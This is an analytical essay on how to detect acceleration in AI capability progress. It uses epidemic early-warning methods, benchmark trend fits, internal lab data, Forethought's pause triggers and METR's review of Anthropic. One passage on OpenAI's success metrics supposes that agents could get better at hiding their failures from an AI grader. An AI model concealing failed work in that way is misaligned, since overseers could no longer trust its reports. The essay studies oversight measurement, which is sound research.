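The share of businesses using AI can't exceed 100%, so its proportional growth must eventually slow. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows the Census figure rising from 17.3% of all businesses in November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026, a continuous growth rate of 0.40 a year. Allen reports 68% growth for the year to September 2025, under the old survey question. That is a continuous rate of 0.52, so the growth rate appears to have fallen by 23%.

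Log-odds correct for the ceiling, just as they do for a variant's share. If use was about 10% in September 2025, the log-odds rose by 0.56 over the previous year and then at 0.50 a year under the new question. On this scale, growth slowed by only about 10%, which the change of question could easily explain. The correction assumes that every business might eventually use AI. If the real ceiling is lower, growth will slow sooner. Even after the number of users stops rising, each of them may keep using AI more.

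Revenue is the amount of use multiplied by the price, so on a logarithmic scale their growth rates add up. If use grows 8-fold a year while prices halve each year, revenue grows 4-fold a year. If prices then stop falling, revenue growth rises to 8-fold a year even though use is growing no faster. Nolan reports that price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown 52% instead of 47%, so they explain very little of the slowdown from 144%. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI also cut prices aggressively, so its use probably grew faster than its revenue.

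A shortage of computers can also hide growth in demand, much as a shortage of tests can flatten the case count in an epidemic. Todd expected the computer shortage to slow Anthropic down. Flat revenue is therefore ambiguous unless the analyst knows whether the company was turning customers away or raising prices.

Automated use mainly distorts token volumes. Suppose 1,000 people each send a model 100 requests a day. If 20 of them switch to AI agents that each make 5,000 requests a day, total daily requests nearly double, from 100,000 to 198,000, with no new users. A switch to reasoning models would also raise token counts without adding users. Such increases reflect real demand for computing power, but they are not evidence that AI is spreading to more people or that the extra work has any value.

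A platform that labels automated requests could treat them as the new variant and track the log-odds of their share. It would then detect the coming change while agents still made up a few per cent of traffic. Outsiders usually see only total usage, but they can compare it with a series that automation affects less, such as the number of paying customers. If growth in token use accelerates and growth in customer numbers doesn't, the most likely explanation is heavier use per customer.

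## Looking for warning signs before the trend changes

An alarm based on capability, usage or revenue can sound only after the acceleration has begun. Epidemiologists use the term "early warning" for two ways of trying to anticipate a rise in cases. One looks for statistical changes in case counts as a disease approaches the point where it can spread. The other uses data that respond sooner than case counts, such as traces of virus in wastewater, which can appear before infected people take a test. The first method suits AI poorly, but AI companies have several kinds of internal data that might work for the second.

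### Slower recovery near a tipping point

A disease that has almost disappeared from a country still arrives from abroad now and then. If R is 0.5, each imported case leads to an average of 2 cases in total, including itself (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …). If R is 0.9, the total is 10. As R approaches 1, a small disturbance takes longer to die out, even before any large outbreak. This is called *critical slowing down*.

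A simple model predicts how it would appear in data. Let x be the gap between the number of cases and its usual level. The gap shrinks at a rate k, while random shocks keep disturbing it. In a short time dt, the shrinking reduces the variance of x, V, by about 2kV dt, and the shocks add σ² dt, where σ is their strength. The variance settles where these two amounts are equal, so

V = σ² ÷ 2k

After one time step, a fraction exp(−k) of the gap remains, plus new shocks independent of it. The autocorrelation, which is the correlation between each value and the one before it, is therefore exp(−k).

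| Recovery rate k | Steps for a gap to halve | Variance if σ = 1 | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 5.0 | 0.90 |

As k falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the variance rises fivefold and the autocorrelation rises from 0.61 to 0.90. The analyst doesn't need to know why k is falling, so in principle the method works even for a disease that nobody understands well. But stronger shocks would raise the variance without any change in k, so a rise in variance alone doesn't show that k is falling.

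### The record in outbreaks

The method works well in simulations where conditions change slowly. *Anticipating the emergence of infectious diseases* (Brett, Drake and Rohani, 2017) found good support for it across a range of models. *Detecting critical slowing down in high-dimensional epidemiological systems* then tested it on five models of a measles-like disease, the most complex of which simulated individual people. In the simulations, vaccination fell from 92% to 70% over 15 years, and critical slowing down appeared before the disease returned.

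There is less evidence from real outbreaks. Harris, Hay and Drake (2020) reported the first test in *Early warning signals of malaria resurgence in Kericho, Kenya*, and nine of the ten statistics they calculated rose as predicted. Tredennick, O’Dea and colleagues (2022) still described such studies as scarce in *Anticipating infectious disease re-emergence and elimination*. *Forecasting infectious disease emergence subject to seasonal forcing* cites earlier work that found it much harder to forecast a disease becoming established than dying out.

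COVID-19 was a much harder test. *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave* (Dablander, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2022) reports ten statistics for each of 27 European countries in the months around the start of the second wave. In theory, nine of the ten should have risen. Of the 270 results, 22 were significant rises and 61 were significant falls. Germany had one rise and six falls.

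The theory assumes that an epidemic settles at a low level before R slowly rises towards 1. In 2020, R began to rise while the first wave was still declining, and it typically went from its lowest point to its highest in 42 days. The decline of the first wave pulled most of the statistics down. When Dablander and colleagues simulated an epidemic that stayed at an R of 0.5 for 200 days before R rose, the variance and autocorrelation increased as predicted. When R stayed at 0.5 for only 50 days, both statistics fell at first, whether or not a second wave followed, so the fall could not serve as a warning either. In realistic simulations, the standard test for a rise detected almost none of the coming waves.

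The test was part of the problem, because it compares the data with a series that has no trend, while the real series was falling. Dablander and colleagues cite work by Boettiger and Hastings showing that it can be better to compare a model that has a tipping point with one that doesn't. They also cite earlier evidence from Proverbio and colleagues that the statistics can fail for COVID-19. Even a successful warning would be hard to interpret, because the mean and variance keep rising after R has passed 1, as theory predicts.

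O'Brien and Clements (2021) were more optimistic in *Early warning signal reliability varies with COVID-19 waves*. They combined variance, autocorrelation and skewness (how lopsided the distribution of counts is) for 24 countries and found that the combination could predict rises in cases, but its reliability varied between waves. A systematic review, *The potential of resilience indicators to anticipate infectious disease outbreaks*, reports a false-negative rate of 62% in O'Brien's analysis of the first wave, when the time series were short and variable. Another study in the review found warning signs before the first wave in 7 of 9 countries, but did not report how early the warnings came or how many were false.

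Dablander and colleagues suggest that simply estimating R and forecasting when it will pass 1 may be about as cheap and more reliable.

### Why the method doesn't suit AI

The first difficulty is that there are too few data points. The standard error of an autocorrelation ρ estimated from n values is roughly √((1 − ρ²)/n). Suppose an analyst compared six record scores from before a change with six from after it, and the true autocorrelation had risen from 0.61 to 0.90. The standard error of the difference would be about 0.37, which is larger than the difference itself. Reducing the standard error to half the difference would require about 37 records in each period, which would take more than ten years to collect at the recent average of one record every 1.7 months.

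AI also has no stable level to return to, so an analyst could instead subtract the trend and study the deviations from it. If the trend then bends upwards, all the later deviations from the old line are positive and growing, which raises both the variance and the autocorrelation. The acceleration itself would cause these increases, so they would give no advance warning of it.

The closest thing AI has to a tipping point is the threshold of 1 for Burtsev's R_AI, above which an extra gain in capability grows instead of fading. Critical slowing down should therefore occur near that threshold. With the same invented values as before (an R_AI of 0.8, a six-month delay before improvements return to research, and progress of one unit a year), an extra gain would take about 15 years to fade by half under Burtsev's equations. Nobody could observe such a slow recovery in the existing data, let alone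 notice it getting slower. If an acceleration came from a newly invented training method, there might be no gradual approach to a threshold.

### Data that arrive earlier

Testing wastewater gives an early warning because it shortens the delay between an infection and the first sign of it. Some data from AI companies could do the same, since staff use new models before the public does. Other data might measure a cause of faster progress. If AI is taking over research work, for example, better models could follow months later.

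In either case, the analyst needs to know how far ahead the indicator moves, and can't learn this while growth is steady. As with late model releases, a constant delay doesn't change the slope of the trend, so an indicator with a six-month lead looks the same as one with no lead measured in different units. The analyst can estimate the delay only after both series bend. Epidemiologists can compare wastewater with cases over many waves in many cities, but AI has had perhaps two accelerations, and most of the published figures from inside companies start in 2026.

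### AI use, code and experiments at OpenAI

OpenAI has published two reports on how much its own researchers use AI. *Research acceleration* (2026) came out on 6 September, and a second report with the same main title came out on 18 November. The table combines the September report with the later figures in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
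|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Success on tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Median researcher's AI use per day, at list prices | over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
| Agent workdays for each researcher's workday | 3.1 (mid-August) | 5.7 |

Spending on AI has changed the most. Emberson fitted trends with breakpoints to the data in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. A doubling every month is a growth rate of 8.3 a year, compared with 2.3 a year for METR's time horizon. The two don't rise in proportion, and a sharp bend in spending doesn't imply an equally sharp bend in capability.

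Spending can also rise without any effect on progress. OpenAI values its own use at the prices it charges customers, so a switch to a more expensive model would raise the figure even if the agents did the same work. Researchers may also leave agents running on tasks of little value because the company pays.

AI-written code is closer to research output, but it has a similar problem. In September, OpenAI reported that experiments per active experimenter had reached a record in August, although its supply of computing power had also grown. Grendel1209 (2026) notes in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that by November, the use of agents had risen about 900% since July and lines of code per contributor had also risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. The extra code may have made each experiment better, or much of it may have been of little use. A shortage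 of computing power could also have limited the number of experiments.

Even useful code speeds up only part of research. If coding takes a share c of a project's time and AI makes it s times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − c + c/s)

If coding takes half of a project's time and becomes eight times as fast, the project finishes only 1.8 times as fast. Even instantaneous coding would only double the project's speed. OpenAI similarly expects the work that is hardest to automate to become the bottleneck, and warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its figures.

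### Tasks that AI completes unaided

The success rate on delegated tasks is a better candidate, because agents have to produce something that works. But it also depends on which tasks people delegate, and OpenAI's mix of tasks changed during the year. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). Suppose these were the only two kinds of task and the agents never improved. If the checks went from a fifth of all tasks to half, the overall success rate would still rise from 36% to 52%.

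In the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The measured success rate could therefore rise faster than the true one if agents got better at hiding their failures, or if harder tasks more often had unclear outcomes.

Two measurements, in March and October, can show that the success rate rose but not whether the rise is accelerating. An analyst would need several more at regular intervals. Over those seven months, the log-odds of success rose by 1.05 on two-to-four-hour tasks and by 1.28 on four-to-eight-hour tasks. A larger rise over the next seven months, on the same mix of tasks, would be an acceleration.

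A company could remove much of the uncertainty by saving a few hundred real research tasks and giving the same ones to each new internal model. Any rise in scores would then come from the models, not the choice of tasks. The test should give a warning some weeks before public benchmark scores do, because the company could run it before releasing the model. The company would lose part of that lead if it published slowly, as when OpenAI's October figures came out on 18 November.

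Anthropic's data offer a rough check on whether such indicators move first. Its index of research work led by its model Claude, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to The Rundown AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR attributes most of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI but thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. If progress was already faster in late 2025, the index rose after the acceleration had begun. These data provide no evidence that the index gives early warning, though AI could still have been helping in smaller ways that the index doesn't count, and the index relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

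### Surveys and measured productivity

Asking staff is the quickest way to find out whether AI is helping them. In May 2026 METR reviewed the survey evidence in Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with that conclusion on other grounds but thought the survey provided little evidence for it. It criticised the small sample, the framing of the questions and the lack of detail in the answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

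A single answer matters in a small survey. Suppose none of 15 employees thinks a model could replace a junior researcher. If those 15 are a random sample, up to 18% of the company's employees could still think so (the 95% upper limit). If none of 100 sampled employees thought so, the limit would be 3%.

A larger sample doesn't help if people misjudge how AI affects their own work. METR cites its earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. In a trial in early 2025, METR found that AI slowed experienced software developers down by about 20%, although they believed it had sped them up by about 20%. Survey estimates of AI's speedup can therefore rise because staff have become more enthusiastic about AI, even if they aren't working faster.

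OpenAI's later survey of 101 people asked about a trade-off instead. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months' access to frontier agents. This is harder to answer carelessly than a question about percentage speed-ups, but the choice was hypothetical. In OpenAI's interviews, researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that AI had helped to produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. This is only an impression from interviews about two models, but if AI goes from carrying out experiments to suggesting which ones to run, that would remove one of the bottlenecks that limit the effect of faster coding.

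A randomised trial gives better evidence than any survey. The company allows AI on a randomly chosen set of tasks, forbids it on the rest, and compares how long the two groups take. Smaller effects require larger trials. If the natural logarithms of the task times have a standard deviation of 1, detecting a 20% speed-up at two standard errors takes about 240 tasks in each group, while detecting a doubling of speed takes 17. Trials on that scale are practical for a large company, though researchers who depend on AI may resist working without it.

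If AI is speeding up progress, measured productivity should rise before capability does, because new research takes time to reach a finished model. However, no public study appears to have measured this delay. A trial can also show faster work on individual tasks while a shortage of computing power or good ideas holds back the whole project. METR asked Anthropic to report other evidence that could give earlier warning. It also pointed out that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that progress could accelerate substantially before AI can do all the research.

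### Forethought's two warning signs

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a rough research note, proposes signs that would require a company to act. It considers AI extremely dangerous if it could triple the 2020–23 pace of software progress. For example, if the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality used to halve every 12 months, it would then halve every four months. Forethought wants companies to pause development before reaching that point unless they have strong protections, such as security that could stop a state from stealing the model.

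The first sign is three years' worth of software progress in 18 months, if AI is a plausible cause. In the example, that means cutting the computing power needed for training to one-eighth. The 18-month window makes a lucky run less likely to trigger a pause. If AI is very likely to be the cause, Forethought would instead accept one year's worth of progress in six months. It recommends measuring every two months.

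Both versions measure an average pace, which is lower than the current pace when progress is speeding up. Assuming perfect and continuous measurement, the next table shows when each version would trigger, relative to the moment the pace reaches three times the old one.

| How the pace changes | 18-month version | Six-month version |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every two years | 5 months before | 11 months before |
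| Doubles every year | 1 month after | 4 months before |
| Jumps straight to three times | 9 months after | 3 months after |

The 18-month version therefore gives useful warning only if the acceleration is quite gradual. The six-month version is much faster, but it would be more vulnerable to noise and requires stronger evidence that AI is the cause. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic's own threshold also uses a doubled pace but can apply when the company only expects the pace to double.

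Forethought recognises that its first sign would fail in a sudden acceleration, so its second is a test of what AI can do. A company might give a model ten research tasks and treat five successes as a reason to pause. The test only has to be easy enough that a model capable of tripling the pace of research would almost certainly pass, so the company doesn't have to estimate how much the model would speed up research.

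Such a test would produce many false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of new models could triple the pace, and that 99% of those would pass the test, along with half of the harmless ones. A model that passed would have only an 18% chance of being dangerous, while one that failed would have a 0.2% chance. Forethought suggests following a pass with a trial in which a few employees use the model. If the company then goes ahead, it should review the decision every month for six months.

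This is a more realistic use of internal data than predicting the date of an acceleration. It doesn't require a known lead time, and a rise in AI use or lines of code can't trigger it. But it depends on choosing the right tasks. Forethought estimates that tripling the pace would probably require AI that can automate more than 75% of AI research tasks. If the ten tasks covered only coding, a model could pass them while research still had a serious bottleneck elsewhere, such as in deciding which experiments to run. A model could also fail tasks that were much harder than most research work, yet still speed up the rest enough to matter.

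## Testing the methods on the 2024 acceleration

AI capability seems to have begun improving faster in 2024 on both the ECI and METR's time horizons. We now have more than two years of data since the change, so we can compare what happened with what an analyst could have seen at the time.

### How large the change was, and when it came

When Ho and colleagues ran their alarm on real scores, it put the break in April 2024. The frontier rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it, a ratio of 1.95. Their threshold was 2, so the alarm did not sound. Epoch AI later fitted two joined lines to the 17 models that set ECI records between December 2021 and December 2025. The best-fitting break was on 8 April 2024, with slopes of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after, a ratio of 1.85. Both results come from the same method and largely the same scores, so the second does not independently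 confirm the first.

There is fairly good evidence that the trend changed, even though both ratios were below 2. When Epoch AI resampled its data, the 90% interval for the ratio ran from 1.3 to 3.1. Two lines also fitted better than one in 80% to 90% of the resamples, even after a penalty for the extra parameters, including the date of the break.

The date is much less certain. Its 90% interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024, partly because hardly any models set records in that period. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, and no model beat it until Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024.

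A single entry in the list can also move the date of the break. Epoch AI's 2025 list gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132.3 and a release date of 24 May 2024. The September 2026 list has two versions of that model, one from May with a score of 127.2 and one from September with 132.7. The 2025 list therefore seems to have combined the May date with the September version's score. Without that entry, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sets the record in June 2024, the best break moves to 13 May, and the ratio rises to 1.98.

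Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration on METR's time horizons, of 40%, and dated it later, to October 2024. The dates probably differ partly because the first reasoning models made a big jump on the ECI but not on METR's tasks. OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview on 12 September 2024. o1-mini beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 6 points on the ECI, almost a year's progress at the old pace. But o1-preview had a horizon of 22 minutes on METR's tasks, barely longer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 19.

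When two fitted lines must join, the steeper one has to start before a jump in the data to reach the higher level. In its September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line was 4.7 points higher and rose 7.8 points a year faster. Extended backwards, the two lines cross 4.7 ÷ 7.8 = 0.6 years earlier, in February 2024. A jump in September 2024 can therefore produce an estimated break in the spring.

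The size of the acceleration in METR's data depends on the comparison. Ho and colleagues describe it as a change in doubling time from seven months to four, which is a 75% rise in the growth rate. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019 and 89 days for models since 2024, which makes the growth rate since 2024 2.2 times the rate for the whole period.

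### Comparing eight curves

A broken line is only one way to describe faster progress. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI tested eight curves.

| Curve | How progress behaves |
|---|---|
| Straight line | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Separate straight lines for reasoning models and others |
| Broken line | One straight line, or two if the data favour a break |
| Log-augmented line | The pace keeps rising, but by less and less |
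| Quadratic | The pace rises steadily |
| Power law | The pace rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | The pace rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbola | Progress becomes infinite at a finite date |

Epoch AI fitted each curve to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2. It started with the earliest models, used each curve to predict the later ones, then added one more data point and repeated. The first ECI forecast used data up to June 2024. Epoch AI had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the next six months. It also prepared each series in four ways, for example by using only record-setters or only the main numbered releases of three large developers, and the broad conclusions stayed the same.

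Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models fit best across the first three measures. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. A single straight line fit best on WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained their models for such conditions, but the record before reasoning models may also have been too short to show a change in trend.

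No single growth curve clearly performed best on the three accelerating measures. Epoch AI tested the rankings by repeatedly leaving out a small part of the data. A curve counted among the best performers if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these tests, and several curves with a rising pace met that threshold.

A one-time speedup is hard to tell apart from a continuing acceleration. Suppose an index rises by 8 points a year for two years and then by 15 points a year for two more. A quadratic curve can stay within about 1.5 points of that broken line throughout, which is close to the normal scatter of ECI records. If both are extended past the data, they differ by about 3 points after one year and about 9 after two. The data can therefore show that progress sped up but not whether it will keep speeding up.

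Epoch AI's method prevents a curve from fitting random variation in the scores it has to predict. But it can't remove all hindsight, because by 2026 people knew that reasoning models were important. An analyst in mid-2024 would have had no reason to include a split between reasoning and other models among the candidates.

### What an analyst could have known at the time

Neither scale was public in 2024. METR introduced time horizons in March 2025, and Ho and colleagues wrote their paper later that year. An exact reconstruction is impossible, because nobody calculated ECI scores from the benchmark results available in 2024. The rough reconstruction below is an illustration that uses Epoch AI's scores from December 2025, with the Gemini entry replaced as above. For each date, it leaves out every model released afterward.

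| Data up to | Latest record | Gain in 12 months | Best fit with two joined lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.0 | 4.2 points | Slowdown in April 2022 |
| December 2024 | o1, 142.3 | 16.5 points | Slowdown in March 2022 or acceleration in June 2024 |
| June 2025 | o3-pro, 148.8 | 18.8 points | Acceleration in May 2024, from 8 to 18 points a year |

In mid-2024, the method would have given the wrong answer. Epoch AI's best estimate is that the acceleration had already begun by then, but the data suggested a slowdown because GPT-4 had held the record for almost a year and the models that beat it were only slightly better.

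By the end of 2024, the analyst would have seen two large gains, from o1-mini and o1. But an early slowdown fitted the whole series about as well as a recent acceleration, with total squared errors of 114 and 118. The slowdown depended on the four oldest records, which came out within 14 weeks of each other and have very uncertain scores. Without them, the pace would have appeared to jump from about 2 points a year to about 25. The estimate of 25 would have rested mainly on two models from one company, and it was far above the pace that followed.

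An expected-range alarm would have taken a few months longer. Suppose the analyst had fitted a line to the records up to June 2024 and calculated a range that should contain a new record 90% of the time. o1's score of 142.3 in December was just below the upper limit of 143.3. The first score above the range was o3's 146.8 on 16 April 2025, when the limit was 146.3. That was seven months after the first reasoning models and about a year after the estimated break.

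By June 2025, the ratio of the two slopes was 2.3, high enough to set off Ho and colleagues' alarm. With data up to December 2025, the ratio falls to 1.98 and the alarm would have switched off. The one-off jump in September 2024 accounted for part of the apparent acceleration.

METR's scores gave a weaker signal. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to o1 in December 2024, the horizon rose from 5.4 to 39 minutes, doubling every 7.4 months, which was no faster than the long-run trend. In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) reported the first public signs of a change. Models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of about three months. But there were only six models from 2024 and early 2025, and Kwa and colleagues called the gap from the long-run trend "difficult to distinguish from noise". The gap persisted when they changed details of the method, such as giving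 partial credit for unfinished tasks.

The caution was justified, but the possible acceleration already made a large difference to forecasts. In a summary published with its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR calculated that using only the 2024 and 2025 models would bring forward the forecast date for AI that can do month-long tasks by about two and a half years. A later version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, added o3 and still said only that the trend "may have accelerated since 2024".

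The evidence became much stronger in January 2026, partly because METR changed its tasks. GPT-4's measured horizon fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes and o3's rose from 94 to 121, although neither model had changed. The growth between the two models went from 17-fold to 35-fold, which shortens the doubling time from 6.1 months to 4.9. The new chart therefore shows a clearer acceleration than anybody could have seen in the 2025 scores.

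Ho and colleagues extended the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024 and found that this forecast would have slightly underestimated progress over the next year. They chose that date because it was just before reasoning models arrived, which made it the worst time for such a forecast.

### Did reasoning models cause it?

The timing fits, and so does Epoch AI's finding that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year with reasoning models and 6 with non-reasoning models. But the 6 is an average over two very different periods. Non-reasoning models gained almost nothing between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. From then until GPT-4.5 in February 2025, their records rose by about 11 points a year, not far below the pace of reasoning models. Some of that gain may have been catching up after the stall, but it still suggests that something besides reasoning was helping.

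Epoch AI says that, within a few months, models began to write out their reasoning, developers let them use more computing power for each answer, and reinforcement learning became a larger part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Non-reasoning models could also have benefited from reinforcement learning. Public scores can't separate these causes, because new models usually combined all of them.

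### A temporary gain from reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning was the main cause, the faster pace might not last. Suppose a developer uses 1% of its computing power for reinforcement learning, and its total computing power grows fourfold a year. In the first year, it can increase reinforcement learning 40-fold by raising that share to 10%. Another 40-fold increase would take all of its computing power, and after that reinforcement learning could grow only fourfold a year. (These numbers are invented.)

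Kwa and colleagues raised a similar possibility in 2025. They thought growth might have sped up because models were being trained to carry out long sequences of actions, and that this training could give a one-time boost from making the easiest improvements first. On balance, though, they expected it to keep growth faster than before.

So far, the ECI shows no sign of the boost wearing off. The frontier rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If the boost were temporary, the second rate should have been lower, unless another source of progress took over as the boost faded. The constant pace is also evidence against the curves in which progress keeps speeding up, at least over this period.

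### An artefact of the tests

The acceleration on both scales could also be an artifact of the tests. One possible cause is the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data, where tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. The timing is suspicious, since frontier models had entered that range by the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and left it between o1-preview and o1 in late 2024.

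But this flat stretch probably didn't cause the acceleration in METR's chart, because METR's original horizons closely match Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of the models' underlying ability. The change of tasks in January 2026 is a more serious concern, because it raised the measured growth rate since 2024 by about a fifth.

Lewis suspected that newer, multi-step tests had distorted both scales. Epoch AI's mathematics index also accelerated, even though it consists of maths questions rather than multi-step computer tasks. But it mixes old and new benchmarks, some of which also feed into the ECI, so it can't completely rule out an artefact. Progress in coding and mathematics most likely really did speed up, but the tests make it uncertain by how much.

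### An S-curve that had already passed its midpoint

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, proposed in February 2026 that growth might be about to level off. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models:

horizon = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here d is the release date, σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the steepness and timing. The curve is steepest at its inflection point, where it reaches half of γ. Ge and colleagues estimated that the inflection point fell on 6 June 2025. The frontier was then at roughly 100 minutes, so the ceiling would be about 200 minutes.

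Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to horizons in minutes instead of their logarithms, which gives the newest models nearly all the weight. A 10% error for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which has a horizon of 162 minutes, counts 900 times as much as a 10% error for GPT-4, which has a horizon of 5.4 minutes. The S-curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential trend. But METR had fitted its trend to the logarithms, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

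Later models exceeded the ceiling of 200 minutes. The last model on their list came out on 19 November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 followed five days later with an estimated horizon of 289 minutes, though that estimate was uncertain enough to be compatible with the ceiling. The next estimate was too high to be compatible with it. Cotra gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and the lower end of its interval was 5.3 hours. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours, eight times the ceiling.

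Ge and colleagues preferred a second model, which multiplies one S-curve for basic capability by a factor that includes another for reasoning. Its inflection points were in November 2024 and June 2026. It stayed close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026 and then levelled off. On METR's original seven-month trend, the horizon would have reached only about five hours by then, but Claude Mythos Preview had already reached about 17. The second model was therefore too low even before its predicted plateau.

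METR's old tasks had become too easy to be a proper test of that plateau. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) already described them as "nearly saturated". The harder tasks that METR introduced in November 2026 showed no plateau.

The idea behind the second model is harder to dismiss. Ge and colleagues proved that several S-curves multiplied together can look exponential for a long time, as each new technology takes over from the last. If there are k technologies with inflection points α apart, then between the first and last of these points the logarithm of capability is roughly

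−(α/2)(k − x/α)²

where x is time. The slope of this expression is k − x/α, which falls steadily. With a fixed set of technologies, growth on a logarithmic scale therefore slows down, and an acceleration like the one in 2024 requires a new technology that was not in the set. Ge and colleagues could add reasoning to their model because it had already arrived. They leave it to experts on AI to judge whether another breakthrough of that size will follow.

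## Testing the methods on Anthropic's acceleration in 2025 and 2026

The 2024 acceleration became clear only in hindsight. Anthropic's models seem to have started improving faster around October 2025, and this time the company published its first estimates within about six months. METR later studied models that Anthropic had not released. We can therefore compare what insiders and outsiders could see while the change was still under way, and examine how Anthropic responded.

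### One chart, two slopes

Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, the AECI, from internal and public benchmarks. AECI scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's, but their slope shows whether Anthropic's models are improving faster than before. In April 2026, the company published two estimates of that slope in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical report that accompanied the model.

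| Assumed break | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

Moving the break one model later, or about ten weeks, more than doubles the ratio. Ho and colleagues' alarm, which requires a ratio of 2, would have sounded for the later break but not the earlier one. The second slope depends mainly on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which came out 61 days apart. If each score has an independent error of 2 points, the error in that slope is about 17 points a year.

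Anthropic wrote that it didn't know whether the steeper slope would continue. Mythos Preview was the first of a new family of models, apparently larger than the Opus family, so its score could have reflected a one-off jump. The first pair of slopes puts that score about 5 points above the old trend. After a one-off jump, later models would stay about 5 points above the old trend, but if the pace had changed, the gap would keep growing by about 13 points a year.

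| Months after Mythos Preview | Gap if it was a jump | Gap if the pace had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 points | 5 points |
| 3 | 5 points | 8 points |
| 6 | 5 points | 12 points |

In April the two explanations fitted equally well, and no statistical method could have distinguished them. With errors of about 2 points, one new record after six months would probably have been enough to distinguish them, but one after three months would not.

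Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and fit the old trend. This is weak evidence for some readers' conclusion that Mythos Preview was an outlier, because Opus 4.7 belonged to the older family and could hardly have benefited from a model that was only slightly older.

### What METR found

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined benchmark scores, staff numbers, AI use and the computing power used for training. They did not try the unreleased models.

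In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval leaves out some of the largest uncertainties. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. METR also tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and the ratio ranged from 1.1, which would hardly count as an acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The choice of scale, which Lewis criticised, therefore matters at least as much as the noise in the scores.

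The ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would presumably make 1.9 an overestimate, or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would be a reason to trust the company's own series. Another problem is that Anthropic may have been progressing unusually slowly during the baseline period before late 2025, in which case a return to normal would look like an acceleration.

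After considering other evidence along with the index, most of METR's team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming too easy for its best models, and nobody knows how far progress on tasks with clear answers carries over to other work.

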